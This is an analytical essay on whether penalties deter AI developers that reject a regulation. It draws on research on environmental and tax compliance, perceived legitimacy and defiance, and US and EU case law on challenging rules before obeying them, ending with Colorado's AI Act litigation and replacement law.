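General deterrence requires companies to hear about the punishment of others. To test whether they do, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, chose eight cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had publicised in 2000, with punishments ranging from a few months in prison to a $9 million penalty. They telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 businesses in the same industries and states as the offenders.

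Only 42% of the businesses recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% could recall at least one fine against some company. Of all the businesses, 63% said that hearing about punishment elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most of those that acted had reviewed their environmental programmes, and 32% of all the businesses had put in new equipment. The researchers estimated that 10% to 20% had responded to the case from their own industry.

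Most managers who guessed the fine in the case from their industry gave about a tenth of the actual amount. Managers who thought detection and a fine were more likely were no readier to act than the rest, but those who could describe a specific example of someone else's punishment were. The causation could run the other way, because a manager already working on compliance may pay more attention to such stories.

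Thornton and colleagues explained this with two functions of punishment that have little to do with fear. Hearing about a fined competitor reminds a company to check that its own procedures are working. It also reassures a company that has spent money on compliance that rivals aren't getting away with spending nothing. Both functions work only if the company already intends to obey. After hearing the actual penalty in the case, 85% of the managers thought it reasonable, about 6% thought it too harsh, and most of the others thought it too lenient. Companies that object to a rule would probably come from the group that thought the penalty too harsh, and a rival's fine would not remind or reassure them in these ways.

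Other surveys disagree about how closely managers attend to penalties. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* gave managers regulated under the US Clean Water Act hypothetical choices and found them equally sensitive to the size and likelihood of a fine, much as the expected-penalty formula implies. But the scenarios supplied both figures, and the managers whom Thornton and colleagues interviewed did not know the real ones. In a survey by Oregon's environmental regulator, 38% of companies had made changes over three years after hearing about inspections, but only 14% had done so after hearing about penalties against other firms.

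In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) reported on interviews at 35 chemical and electroplating plants. The general deterrent effect of years of inspection and enforcement mattered far more to managers than any particular punishment, including penalties against their own companies. Companies had come to assume that breaking rules has consequences. AI regulators cannot yet rely on that assumption because their enforcement powers are new.

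### Responsive regulation

The finding that several interventions work better together is often cited in support of responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite set out in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They thought a regulator should begin with persuasion and become harsher only when a company does not cooperate. They drew the available measures as a pyramid, with advice and persuasion, which the regulator uses most, at the base, followed by warning letters, fines, criminal prosecution and, at the top, suspension or loss of the company's licence to operate. The regulator moves back down when the company starts cooperating.

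The approach lets a regulator deal with any of Kagan and Scholz's images of the firm without knowing in advance which one a company fits. Persuasion takes few resources and is enough for a company that would obey once it understood the rule. A calculating company will hold out, which reveals its attitude, and the regulator can then make disobedience expensive. The pyramid needs a severe measure at the top so that companies take the mild ones seriously. Starting with punishment would take more resources and might make a willing company unwilling.

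It also rests on the belief that most people will comply if evaders are punished. Thornton and colleagues quote Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the Second World War. He thought that 20% of people would comply with any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the 5% were caught and punished. His percentages were a guess, but they fit reasonably well with the managers' approval of penalties on other companies.

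The pooled studies support responsive regulation less than they might seem to. In the Campbell review, the category for multiple interventions contained studies that combined several interventions into one measure, for example by adding a manager's estimate of the risk of prosecution to an estimate of the risk of inspection. Such a measure does not show that the regulator tried persuasion first and escalated later. The result for companies comes from six correlations, each taken at a single point in time, so it is compatible with almost any order of interventions.

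John Braithwaite, who co-invented the enforcement pyramid, replied to the second analysis in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016). He found its conclusions credible and welcomed the result on mixed enforcement. Although he had reason to claim more, he wrote that the right mixture of punishment and persuasion, and how exactly to combine them, were still questions for research.

The study of paper mills detected no effect from formal warnings, which are on the lower levels of the pyramid. However, 18 of the 23 regulators issued formal warnings or orders about the two pollutants and only eight imposed a fine, so at least ten issued them without having recently fined anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect warnings to fail there. The data cannot show whether the same warnings would have worked under a regulator with a record of punishing those who ignored them, so the study does not establish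 that relying on warnings is always a waste of time.

EU enforcement already resembles a pyramid, rising from the voluntary Code of Practice through information requests and fines to the withdrawal of a model. California has far fewer options for escalating, since its Attorney General can only sue for a civil penalty. For a developer that rejects a rule, the important step is from persuasion to punishment. Escalation is based on the assumption that a refusal shows unwillingness and that more pressure will overcome it, but research on perceived legitimacy suggests that some companies respond to pressure by resisting harder.

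### Paper mills and AI developers

A paper mill breaks its permit when a monthly reading exceeds a limit, and everyone agrees how to take the reading. Some AI rules also depend on clear facts, such as whether a developer has filed New York's ownership statement or whether its training run exceeds a compute threshold. The results from the mills should carry over best to these rules, and less well to duties that need candour, such as explaining catastrophic risks.

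The amounts of money at stake also differ. The mills' violations usually resulted from problems with maintenance, production levels and staff attention, which a manager could improve at moderate expense, and an average fine of $48,000 was enough to get that attention. An AI rule that delays a model or opens its weights to inspectors can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and the estimate of two-thirds doesn't show whether a fine would make a company give up that much.

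It is also unclear whether large companies respond to punishment as small ones do. About 70% of the sites that Thornton and colleagues surveyed had fewer than 100 employees. In the interviews by Gunningham and colleagues, deterrence of any kind worried small and medium-sized companies far more than large ones. But larger companies in the telephone survey were more likely to say that they had acted on news of a penalty, perhaps because they had staff to spare for it. The leading AI developers are richer than nearly any company in these studies, and their lawyers could easily assess the size of a fine.

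Most environmental managers had not heard about the main case in their own industry, but every leading AI developer would study the Commission's first fine on a competitor within hours. If Shimshack and Ward are right about reputation, that first decision will have an unusually large effect, because nobody knows yet how strict the AI Office is. It could strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on whether the fine is heavy or token.

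Technology companies fined under privacy or platform law would be a closer comparison than mills, but the pooled research predates the most important of those fines. The Campbell team finished its search in 2012, six years before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Nearly half of the review's effect sizes concerned environmental offences, and another 30% concerned financial ones, including price-fixing.

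In one of the eight EPA cases, a large steel producer accused of illegal air pollution at eight mills said it had broken no environmental law. It settled anyway, for a $9 million penalty, $4 million of environmental projects and $85 million of new pollution controls. So a company can spend a great deal on compliance while denying that it did anything wrong. But this company seems to have denied only the breach, whereas an AI developer might deny that the regulator had any right to make the rule.

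## Whether rejecting a rule weakens the effect of penalties

Most companies in the pollution and safety studies probably accepted the rules they broke. The argument that penalties work less well on a company that rejects a rule has four steps:

1. Firms obey partly because they feel they ought to, and not only because they fear punishment.
2. A firm that rejects a rule no longer feels that it ought to obey it.
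3. Such a firm sees any punishment as unjust, and the punishment makes it more determined to resist. This reaction is called defiance.
4. The added resistance outweighs the fear of the fine.

If only the two claims about obligation are true, a regulator can make up for the missing sense of duty with a heavier fine. Penalties fail altogether only if defiance is strong enough to cancel the threat's effect.

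### Duty and fear

Firms break fewer rules than their expected penalties would predict, a pattern economists call the Harrington paradox. Firms may comply because they feel obliged to, but concern for their reputation or overestimating how often they will be inspected would also explain the pattern.

Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, tried to separate Danish farmers' calculated motives, such as the risk of a fine, from normative ones (a sense of duty) and social ones (the wish for other people's approval). They found that duty and social approval influenced compliance as much as calculation did, and that knowing the rules also mattered a great deal. A farm is a business, but often one person makes all its decisions, so the result falls somewhere between a study of individuals and a study of companies. The evidence on motives also has to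 come from the farmers' own accounts, and people may prefer to say that they act from duty.

Research on Australian nursing homes is closer to the case of companies. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 small organisations that ran such homes. They compared each manager's estimate of the risks with the home's compliance, as reported by the manager and as recorded by government inspectors. Homes complied somewhat better when their managers thought violations were likely to be detected. The perceived likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference, and the total expected cost of all the sanctions did not explain compliance.

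Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, tested the theory again with panel data, which track the same nursing homes over time. Inspectors visited the 410 homes, in large cities in four Australian states, between 1988 and 1990, and the researchers interviewed the director of nursing at each one. Again they found only partial support for an effect of the certainty of detection, and none for the rest of the theory.

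These results fit poorly with Becker's formula, in which the size of a fine and its probability matter equally. They show only that the expected penalty did not predict the managers' behavior well, not that the managers obeyed from duty. Nursing-home regulators also had a narrow range of sanctions, so no manager faced a penalty close to 3% of a multinational's turnover.

### Whether rejecting a rule ends the obligation

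A company can think a rule is wrong and still respect the authority that enforces it. Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009), in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, pointed out that earlier research on legitimacy had asked what people thought of authorities but not of the laws. Their three surveys, on taxation, social security and law enforcement, covered both.

Murphy and colleagues studied procedural justice, which means fair treatment in how decisions are made, such as a hearing, reasons, neutrality and respect. They found that fair treatment was more important for compliance among people who questioned the legitimacy of the laws than among people who accepted them. People who doubt a law therefore still respond to how officials treat them. Part of the difference may arise because people who accept a law mostly obey it anyway, which leaves less room for good treatment to improve their behaviour.

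The surveys concern individuals, and they cannot easily establish causation, because people who intend to comply may also remember officials more kindly. In *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, Murphy (2016) surveyed tax offenders and people who had recently dealt with the police, following each group over time. Murphy found that fair treatment promoted compliance even among people who resisted or dismissed the authority, but the study relied on self-reported behaviour.

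Fair treatment has less effect on people who have already decided whether to trust an authority. *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects*, a paper on tax compliance, cites experiments in which having a say affected people's sense of fairness more when they did not know whether to trust the authority than when it was clearly trustworthy or clearly untrustworthy. If companies react similarly, this is another reason to expect the AI Office's first cases to have an unusually large effect.

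Theories about how individuals feel may not apply to organisations. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) thought this one did, because researchers who interviewed managers had often seen perceived unfairness weaken a company's commitment to compliance. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* later used hypothetical scenarios to test the idea on companies' environmental conduct. According to an early summary of the results, fairness and legitimacy mattered only where a company dealt directly with the regulator, as the largest AI developers will with the AI Office.

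### The Vietnam experiment

The best experimental evidence on perceived legitimacy among firms comes from Vietnam. Malesky and Taussig (2019), in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, worked with the national chamber of commerce, which has close ties to the government. The labour ministry was drafting safety rules for hazardous chemicals. The researchers recruited 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi and divided them at random into three groups:

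- 388 firms watched a video about the chamber's work and heard nothing specific about the draft.
- 295 firms received the draft and watched a video explaining its main clauses.
- 517 firms received the same information, and the chamber also asked for their comments on each clause. Later it sent them a report on how the government had responded.

About a year later the chamber sent chemical safety experts to offer each firm a free audit. The auditors knew nothing about the design of the experiment. Of the 830 firms that took part in this second round, 38% refused to let the auditor see the factory.

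Malesky and Taussig asked all the firms, before and after, whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose from 50% to 73% among the consulted firms and from 52% to 69% among the others. Consulted firms were about nine percentage points more likely than the first group to let the auditor in. On average they complied with 40% of the relevant clauses, compared with 36% in the first group and 35% among firms that had only received information.

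The compliance figures depend on the strong assumption that every firm that refused an audit broke every clause. Firms that allowed the audit complied with 61% of clauses on average. If the firms that refused complied with more than about a third of clauses, the benefit of consultation is no longer statistically significant. The finding on access is stronger because it does not need this assumption, although the researchers had not listed access as a measure of compliance in their preregistered plan.

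Consultation apparently worked simply because firms were asked for their views. It did not work by getting them a rule they liked better, since 72% of the consulted firms made no substantive comment, and excluding those that did made the effect, if anything, larger. Information alone made no difference.

The experiment supports the link between perceived legitimacy and cooperation, mainly with evidence of what firms did. It is much weaker evidence about firms that reject a rule. Most of these firms had no strong view of the draft, and only 20% of the first group remembered hearing of it a year later. The question about officials measured confidence in their competence, not belief in their right to make rules. Refusing the audit also carried no penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether a fine works less well on a firm with a low opinion of the regulator.

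Consultation most helped small and medium-sized firms, which usually have no voice in Vietnamese policy. Meta and Google already have lobbyists in Brussels, so an invitation to comment would probably mean less to them.

### Defiance

In *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman (1993) proposed a theory of why the same kind of sanction reduced crime in some studies, increased it in others and had no effect in the rest. He thought that punishment deters people who acknowledge their shame, which they are more likely to do if they think they have been treated fairly. People who see the punishment as unjust may deny the shame, take pride in defying the authority and offend more. Bouffard explains in *Defiance Theory & Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending* that social ties also help determine whether someone feels stigmatised and reacts with rage.

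A company's managers can feel shame or rage, though the company itself cannot. A developer also has something like social ties where it has staff, customers and offices. On Sherman's account, the Commission should expect more defiance from a foreign company that sells little in Europe than from one whose engineers live in Paris.

Experiments with individuals offer some support. In a series of games, Marlon Mooijman and colleagues had 883 people report or hide taxable income, and threatened some of them with fines. The threats often backfired because they signalled that the authority distrusted people, according to Rice Business' *Why Adding Threats to Your Rules Can Backfire*. *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) describes a field experiment in which the authorities warned American taxpayers that they would examine their next returns closely. People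 on low and middle incomes then complied more, but people on high incomes complied less.

The high earners may have been bargaining as well as offended. A taxpayer with a good accountant could expect the warning to lead to a negotiation and start with a lower figure. A well-advised AI company might do the same, and an outsider would have trouble telling that from defiance.

The clearest sign of defiance among organisations again comes from Australian nursing homes. Compliance improved after visits by inspectors who believed in disapproving of the breach while keeping the managers' respect. It fell after visits by inspectors with a more stigmatising attitude, and tolerant and understanding inspectors had results in between. However, May and Winter's *Regulatory enforcement and compliance* (1999) found that on Danish farms the choices of the municipal agencies enforcing the rules mattered more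 than the inspectors' style.

John Braithwaite (2018) concluded that under most conditions punishment provokes more defiance than deterrence. He still thought deterrence could work as one part of a wider strategy, after milder measures have failed, and that punishing an offender who will not change may slightly deter others. His conclusion is about crime in general, and the American paper mills do not fit it well, since the fined mills cut their violations about as much as their neighbours did. But the mills' managers probably accepted that dumping waste in rivers was wrong, whereas a company that thinks its conduct is harmless has more reason to resent a fine.

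### The compliance trap

Australian businesses were in that position when their competition regulator, the ACCC, began to pursue cartels, which are secret agreements between competitors to fix prices or share out customers. Many managers had seen such agreements as a normal part of business. In *The "Compliance" Trap*, Christine Parker (2006) studied what happened between 1997 and 2003, using 83 interviews with ACCC staff, lawyers and business people. She concentrated on four cartel cases that the ACCC considered among its greatest successes.

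The fines were too small to deter anyone who weighed them against the profits. Estimated profits were more than twice the penalties in the case of a cartel of transformer manufacturers, and more than fifty times the penalties in a fire protection case. The ACCC therefore added other kinds of pressure. It publicised its cases, pursued individual managers as well as companies, insisted on admissions of liability and made firms adopt compliance programmes. Its chairman, Allan Fels, told the press how much harm each cartel had done.

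These tactics worked. Only about a fifth of the cartel cases went to court on a disputed point, and the ACCC won nearly all of those. TNT, a freight company, settled for A$6 million in a single afternoon after the ACCC had first sought A$23 million. Company insiders told Parker that bad publicity, legal costs and the distraction of senior managers were reason enough to settle.

But the companies that settled did not necessarily accept that they had done wrong. TNT admitted the conduct for the purposes of the settlement, then said publicly that it had dropped its defence "purely for commercial reasons" and accepted no guilt. This resembles creative compliance, since TNT met the terms of the settlement but defeated its moral purpose. The head of another large company called Fels's conduct "unfair, unjust and immoral". Lawyers described clients who would obey competition law in future but had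 lost their own motivation to do so.

Some businesses also complained to ministers, including the prime minister. Their complaints helped bring about a government review of the competition law, which led to changes in how the ACCC made decisions and used publicity. The government reappointed Fels for less than four years instead of the usual five. It did not reappoint his vigorous deputy and left the post empty for three years.

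A regulator faces the compliance trap when it treats conduct as wrong but business and politicians do not. If it punishes the conduct, it may lose the political support it needs, but enforcing softly to avoid the conflict changes nothing. A regulator can get round the deterrence trap, in which adequate fines would be too large to pay, by using publicity and moral pressure. Parker argued, however, that only political support can get it out of the compliance trap.

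Her evidence shows resentment more clearly than disobedience. The companies paid, adopted the programmes and, by many accounts, took the law more seriously than before. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a gentler approach by the ACCC would have worked better. In 2005 the government announced that it would make cartels a crime, which would be surprising if business had simply won. Australian industry remained concentrated, but that has many causes.

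Parker thought regulators should keep the moral message and refuse settlements that companies later disown. She thought criminal penalties would help chiefly by showing everyone that an offence is serious. Parker and Nielsen's survey of businesses found that seeing the ACCC as a threat had some influence on how firms managed compliance. Seeing it as both strong and fair also improved their attitudes, but only a minority saw it that way.

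An AI developer could object more fundamentally than these firms, which disputed how wrong price-fixing was and how the ACCC behaved, but not Australia's right to have a competition law. A developer that thinks a compute threshold is unrelated to danger would find a regulator's moral language even harder to accept. A regulator may fall into the trap sooner when it oversees a handful of very rich companies that governments are eager to attract.

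### Power and trust

The tax psychologists Erich Kirchler, Erik Hoelzl and Ingrid Wahl combined fear and legitimacy in one model, the "slippery slope" framework. Its two dimensions are power, which is how well taxpayers think the authorities can detect and punish evasion, and trust, which is the belief that the authorities are benevolent and work for the common good. Raising either increases compliance, which is enforced when it comes from power and voluntary when it comes from trust. Each further increase adds less than the one before.

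The effect of each dimension also depends on the other. Trust matters most when power is low, because people then obey only if they want to, and power matters most when trust is low. At maximum power, trust makes no difference, because the authorities can force everyone to obey.

On this model, the AI Office's power has the most effect on a company that does not trust the Office at all. A fine would make little difference to a company that trusts the Office completely, because that company would comply anyway. This is nearly the opposite of the argument that penalties fail against a company that rejects a rule.

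But Kirchler and colleagues add that using power can reduce trust. When trust falls, people see a routine audit as an accusation. They hide more and help the authorities less, the authorities audit more aggressively, and trust falls further. Lower trust also reduces power, because authorities depend partly on tips from the public and insiders. The model is named for this downward spiral. Only maximum power or maximum trust would be stable, and neither exists in practice.

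The effect of a fine therefore depends on how people interpret it as well as on its size. A very low fine makes the authority look weak and discourages honest people. A very high fine, or one for an honest mistake about an unclear law, seems unjust and gives evaders a reason to evade more to recover their losses. A developer fined under AB 2013 for a summary that was not detailed enough could fairly complain that nobody had told it how much detail the law required.

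Researchers have tested the main predictions many times, mostly with questionnaires and imaginary scenarios. Kogler and other researchers ran scenarios in more than 30 countries and found the highest compliance where both trust and power were high, as predicted, according to Psychologie Aktuell's *Trust and legitimate power improve the tax compliance*. Kogler, Muehlbacher and Kirchler's *Testing the slippery slope framework among self-employed taxpayers* (2015) surveyed 476 business owners and found that trust explained part of the link between deterrence and voluntary compliance. This suggests that visibly catching evaders can build trust as well as destroy it.

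Dimitras, Fourlas and Kirchler (2025) describe the framework as extensively validated in experiments and surveys. That is fair for taxpayers' attitudes and stated intentions, but the survey respondents differ considerably from a large company's tax department, and even more from an AI developer.

| Research | Whom it concerns | How far it rests on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Winter and May | Danish farmers, who are both individuals and businesses | For motives, necessarily |
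| Braithwaite and Makkai | Small firms running nursing homes | Partly; also official inspection records |
| Murphy and colleagues | Individuals | Surveys throughout |
| Malesky and Taussig | Mostly small and medium-sized firms | For views of government; access and compliance come from auditors |
| Rice Business on tax games | Individuals | No, but the choices were made in a game |
| *The "Compliance" Trap* | Firms in cartel cases | Largely interviews, with court and press records |
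| Kogler and colleagues | Self-employed individuals | Questionnaire throughout |

### Whether a large enough penalty works anyway

Some scholars think this literature underrates punishment. Gajduschek (2017), writing about Hungary, argued that sanctions are crucial to whether people obey the law, and that Tyler's theory may reflect the English-speaking countries where it began. His argument is about individuals, but an AI regulator also deals with companies from several legal cultures.

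Sanctions may also change beliefs over time. *How the war on drunk driving was won*, published in Works in Progress, argues that punishment can make an offence rarer, which makes it seem less normal, and that people's disapproval then reduces it further. Australian managers' views of price-fixing changed similarly over a generation, although the fines were small, and the law itself, lawyers and trade associations may have influenced them more than the fines did. If beliefs follow enforcement, a developer's rejection of a rule is a poor reason to delay enforcing it, though its views might take years to change.

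The €30 billion company would have to spend €50 million to comply with its duty. At a 10% chance of punishment, a €900 million fine has an expected cost of €90 million, which is enough to make the company obey, but a €300 million fine has an expected cost of only €30 million, which is not. For the company to disobey despite the larger fine, defiance would have to be worth more than €40 million to it.

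Suppose the larger threat also angers the company, so that it would give up an extra €30 million to avoid submitting. The net pressure is then €60 million, and the company still obeys. If it would give up an extra €45 million, the net pressure is only €45 million and it refuses, though it is still closer to obeying than it was under the smaller fine. The larger fine would backfire only if it added more resistance than the €60 million it added in expected cost.

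None of these studies measured that quantity for a company, so the claim that resistance outweighs fear is the weakest step in the argument. It may hold for a person who hides a little income out of spite, since doing so costs little. Shareholders and finance staff would probably stop a large developer from spending tens of millions of euros out of resentment, unless a founder controls the company and cares more about the principle than the money.

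The opposite claim is that a large and certain enough sanction works whatever the firm believes. This is close to true by definition for any company that would give up its principles to avoid a large enough loss, but it is of limited use to a regulator, who may not be able to impose such a sanction. Tyler (2024) summarises research on individuals as finding that the likelihood of punishment affects behaviour most, its speed next and its severity least. The effects are usually real but weak. In one review of drug laws, differences in how people judged the risk explained only about 5% of the variation in behaviour.

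Whether a firm sees a rule as legitimate can affect how likely it is to be penalized for breaking it. The Vietnamese firms that let an auditor in were more likely to think well of the regulation, and those that refused did not disclose their breaches. An AI developer controls most of the evidence that it has broken a reporting rule, and if it rejects the rule and its staff agree, nobody may tell the regulator. The developer's view of the rule would then weaken the penalty's effect by making a fine less likely, even without open defiance.

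## Challenging a rule in court or getting it repealed

A developer that rejects a rule can ask a court to strike it down or lobby the legislature to repeal it. Success would end the duty to comply, which paying a fine does not. But lawsuits take months or years, and much of a penalty's effect is on what the company does in the meantime. If fines build up during the case, the company may obey a rule that the court later strikes down, but if they don't, it can delay complying by filing even a hopeless lawsuit.

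### Penalties that frighten a company out of court

In 1907 Minnesota cut the maximum railway fare from three cents a mile to two and capped rates for many kinds of freight. Selling a ticket above the limit was a felony punishable by a fine of up to $5,000 or five years in prison, and each ticket was a separate offence. Staff who broke the freight law risked 90 days in jail. Shareholders of the Northern Pacific railway thought the rates so low that they amounted to confiscation. They said the company's directors had refused to sue only because of the penalties, so they sued the company and the state themselves the day before the freight law took effect.

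A federal court ordered Minnesota's Attorney General, Edward Young, not to enforce the freight law while the case continued. He enforced it anyway, the court held him in contempt, and he asked the U.S. Supreme Court to release him. The Supreme Court refused in *Ex parte Young* (1908), holding that the law's penalty provisions were unconstitutional on their face, whether or not the rates were too low. It reasoned that penalties that "intimidate the company and its officers from resorting to the courts" had the same result as a law that banned them from suing.

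The decision also let companies challenge state laws in federal court. The Constitution protects states from most lawsuits there, but a company can sue the official who threatens to enforce an unconstitutional law. The U.S. Supreme Court soon applied this rule to Western Union, a telegraph company that faced statutory penalties in Arkansas. xAI relied on the same rule to sue the attorneys general of California and Colorado.

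The justices did not recognise a general right to break a law once in order to test it. They stressed that the validity of a railway rate depends on complicated facts, and that the railways had not had a hearing on those facts. They also quoted an earlier opinion that the question would be "very different" if extreme penalties came only after a court had settled whether the law was valid. A state can therefore threaten ruinous fines against a developer that keeps disobeying after it has lost, but it cannot use them to deter the developer from bringing the case.

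No AI penalty now in force in the United States, including California's $1 million, comes close to being large enough to scare a company out of suing. The daily fines in the FRONTIER Act would be more likely to do so. At $1 million a day, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would owe almost three-quarters of it after a year. To challenge the fines on that ground, the company would still have to show that it had no safer way to reach a judge.

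### When a company can sue first

A company can challenge a rule in court before it is enforced only if it faces a credible threat of enforcement, as xAI did in California, and the legislature has not reserved such disputes for another procedure. The mining company in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994) lost because it did not meet the second condition.

Thunder Basin ran a surface coal mine in Wyoming with about 500 non-union workers, who chose two employees of a miners' union as their safety representatives. Federal rules required the company to post the representatives' names at the mine. The company thought the posting would help the union recruit, and sued before any inspector had cited it. A district judge blocked the rule, but the Supreme Court held that he had no power to hear the case. Congress had set up an independent commission to hear mine operators'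 objections, with an appeal to a federal court, and did not intend companies to bypass the commission by suing early.

The company complained that it had to choose between obeying a rule it thought unlawful and risking fines of up to $5,000 a day. The justices rejected this argument because no fine became payable until the commission and the appeals court had finished their review. They left open the possibility that such a choice could be unconstitutional if obeying were burdensome enough and the penalties strong enough, but having to post two names fell far short of that. Another coal company that had contested the same duty was fined a total of $300.

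Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought that obeying would do the company real harm, because a company that follows an invalid rule almost never recovers its compliance costs. He reasoned that if such harm were enough to let a company sue, suing before enforcement would become the normal way to contest a regulation.

General Electric challenged a much harsher scheme. Under the Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can order a company to clean up hazardous waste without asking a judge. A company that refuses risks daily fines and up to three times the cost of the cleanup. GE called this unconstitutional coercion and lost after a decade of litigation. According to FindLaw's *General Elec. Co. v. Jackson* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reasoned that a company can refuse the order, forcing the agency to sue, and get a hearing before it loses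 any money. The law also excuses a company that had "sufficient cause" to refuse. Two other appeals courts had already reached the same conclusion, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *U.S. EPA's Use of CERCLA Section 106 Administrative Orders Upheld*.

GE had also argued that such an order can depress a company's share price and credit rating before any judge reviews it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *General Electric Co. v. Jackson*. These decisions protect a company's access to a court, but going to court can still be expensive.

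A developer that objects to SB 53 or the RAISE Act can probably sue before the state enforces it, because the Attorney General must bring a civil action to obtain penalties and neither state has created a review body like the mining commission. Under a new federal law, a developer's ability to sue early would depend on whether Congress created such a body.

### Whether fines build up during the case

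A fine can keep growing during a case even if none of it is payable until the case ends. The mining law allowed daily penalties for as long as a violation continued, and an operator that lost would owe all of them. To be safe, a company needs a preliminary injunction, which requires it to show that it will probably win and that waiting would do it harm that money can't repair.

Suppose a developer thinks it has a 30% chance of winning and expects the case to take 18 months. Obeying the rule during that time would cost it $50 million, which it could not recover if it won. If it refuses to obey and loses, the regulator will collect all the penalties that have built up.

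| Penalty (figures for the case invented) | Expected cost of refusing for 18 months | Cheaper than obeying? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million once, as for a single violation of SB 53 | $0.7 million | Yes |
| $100,000 a day, the minimum in Warner's bill | $38 million | Yes |
| $1 million a day, the maximum in the FRONTIER Act | $384 million | No |
| Any of these, with an injunction that rules out later fines | Nothing | Yes, and lawful |

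At $1 million a day, refusing would make sense only if the developer were more than 90% sure of winning, so it would obey and sue. Such a penalty compels obedience during the case even from a company that is fairly confident the rule is invalid. This helps the regulator enforce good rules, but it does harm when the rule is bad.

Even an injunction may not fully protect a developer from penalties. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justice John Paul Stevens thought a state could still punish a company for what it did under an injunction that a higher court later reversed. Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed, and the Supreme Court left the question open. A cautious developer would ask for written immunity as well as a pause in enforcement.

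### Obeying first in the European Union

Under the EU treaties, a private party can challenge a legislative act in court only if the act concerns it directly and individually, which a general law such as the AI Act rarely does. A developer therefore has to wait for a Commission decision addressed to it, such as a fine or a demand for access to a model. It then has two months to sue in the EU's General Court, where it can also argue that the decision rests on an invalid part of the Act.

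Suing does not suspend the decision. The developer can ask the court's president for interim relief, but must show that its case is plausible on its face, that the matter is urgent and that its interests outweigh the public's. Urgency means serious harm that a later victory could not repair. A fine rarely causes such harm, because the Commission can pay the money back with interest, and in competition cases it accepts a bank guarantee while an appeal is pending. Appealing a fine under the AI Act also carries some risk, because the judges can increase it.

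Access to model weights is a more promising ground for interim relief, since nobody can undo a leak. But Amazon's experience under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, suggests irreparable harm is not always enough. The company objected to publishing a searchable archive of the advertisements on its site. The General Court's president suspended the duty in September 2023, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice reinstated it in March 2024. He accepted that having to comply in the meantime would probably cause Amazon serious and irreparable harm, even if it later won its case, but thought the damage that years of delay would do to the law's aims outweighed that harm.

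The difference from the United States is largest for a company that objects to a disclosure. An American developer can try to get a ruling before it discloses anything, while a European decision takes effect unless a judge intervenes. The company in the earlier example, which objects to showing the Commission its weights, would have to hand them over or risk a fine.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats people based on race, sex or other protected characteristics. The law treated a violation as a deceptive trade practice, for which the maximum penalty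 is $20,000, a fiftieth of the maximum under California's SB 53. But Colorado's consumer protection law counts each affected consumer as a separate violation, so the penalties for using a screening tool that discriminated against 1,000 job applicants could reach $20 million.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a case summary with the court's docket, the company made six constitutional claims. It argued that the law would make developers promote Colorado's views on contested subjects such as racial justice. It pointed in particular to an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It also objected to Colorado's reach, complaining of burdensome nationwide requirements that would "substitute Colorado's political preferences"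 for a national goal of American dominance in AI. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), a report by a Colorado public radio station, quotes that passage. In the terms used earlier, xAI was objecting both that the law was invalid and that the wrong government had made it.

On 24 April the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important to the public. xAI had made an equal protection claim, so the judge allowed the department to join the same day.

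Also on 24 April, Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, joined xAI in asking the court to suspend the case. In the motion, he said he did not intend to write the rules the law required until the legislative session was over, or to enforce the law until the rules were finished (quoted in StateScoop, 2026). Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung turned the parties' agreement into a binding order.

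The order favours companies more than the word "pause" suggests. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), Weiser may not start enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Read literally, this permanently exempts what companies do during that time, which answers the question that *Edgar v. MITE* left open. The limit on enforcement does not mention xAI, so it seems to protect every company. It also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. In return, xAI must file its request within 28 days of the final adoption of the state's rules.

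### The replacement law

Colorado's legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. It passed by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, so the original law never took effect. According to the law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the replacement dropped the duty of care against discrimination, the risk management programmes, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report problems to the Attorney General.

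The new law mainly requires businesses to tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Developers must give their business customers documentation about the system. The maximum penalty is unchanged because the state still enforces the law through its consumer protection act. But the Attorney General must first give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

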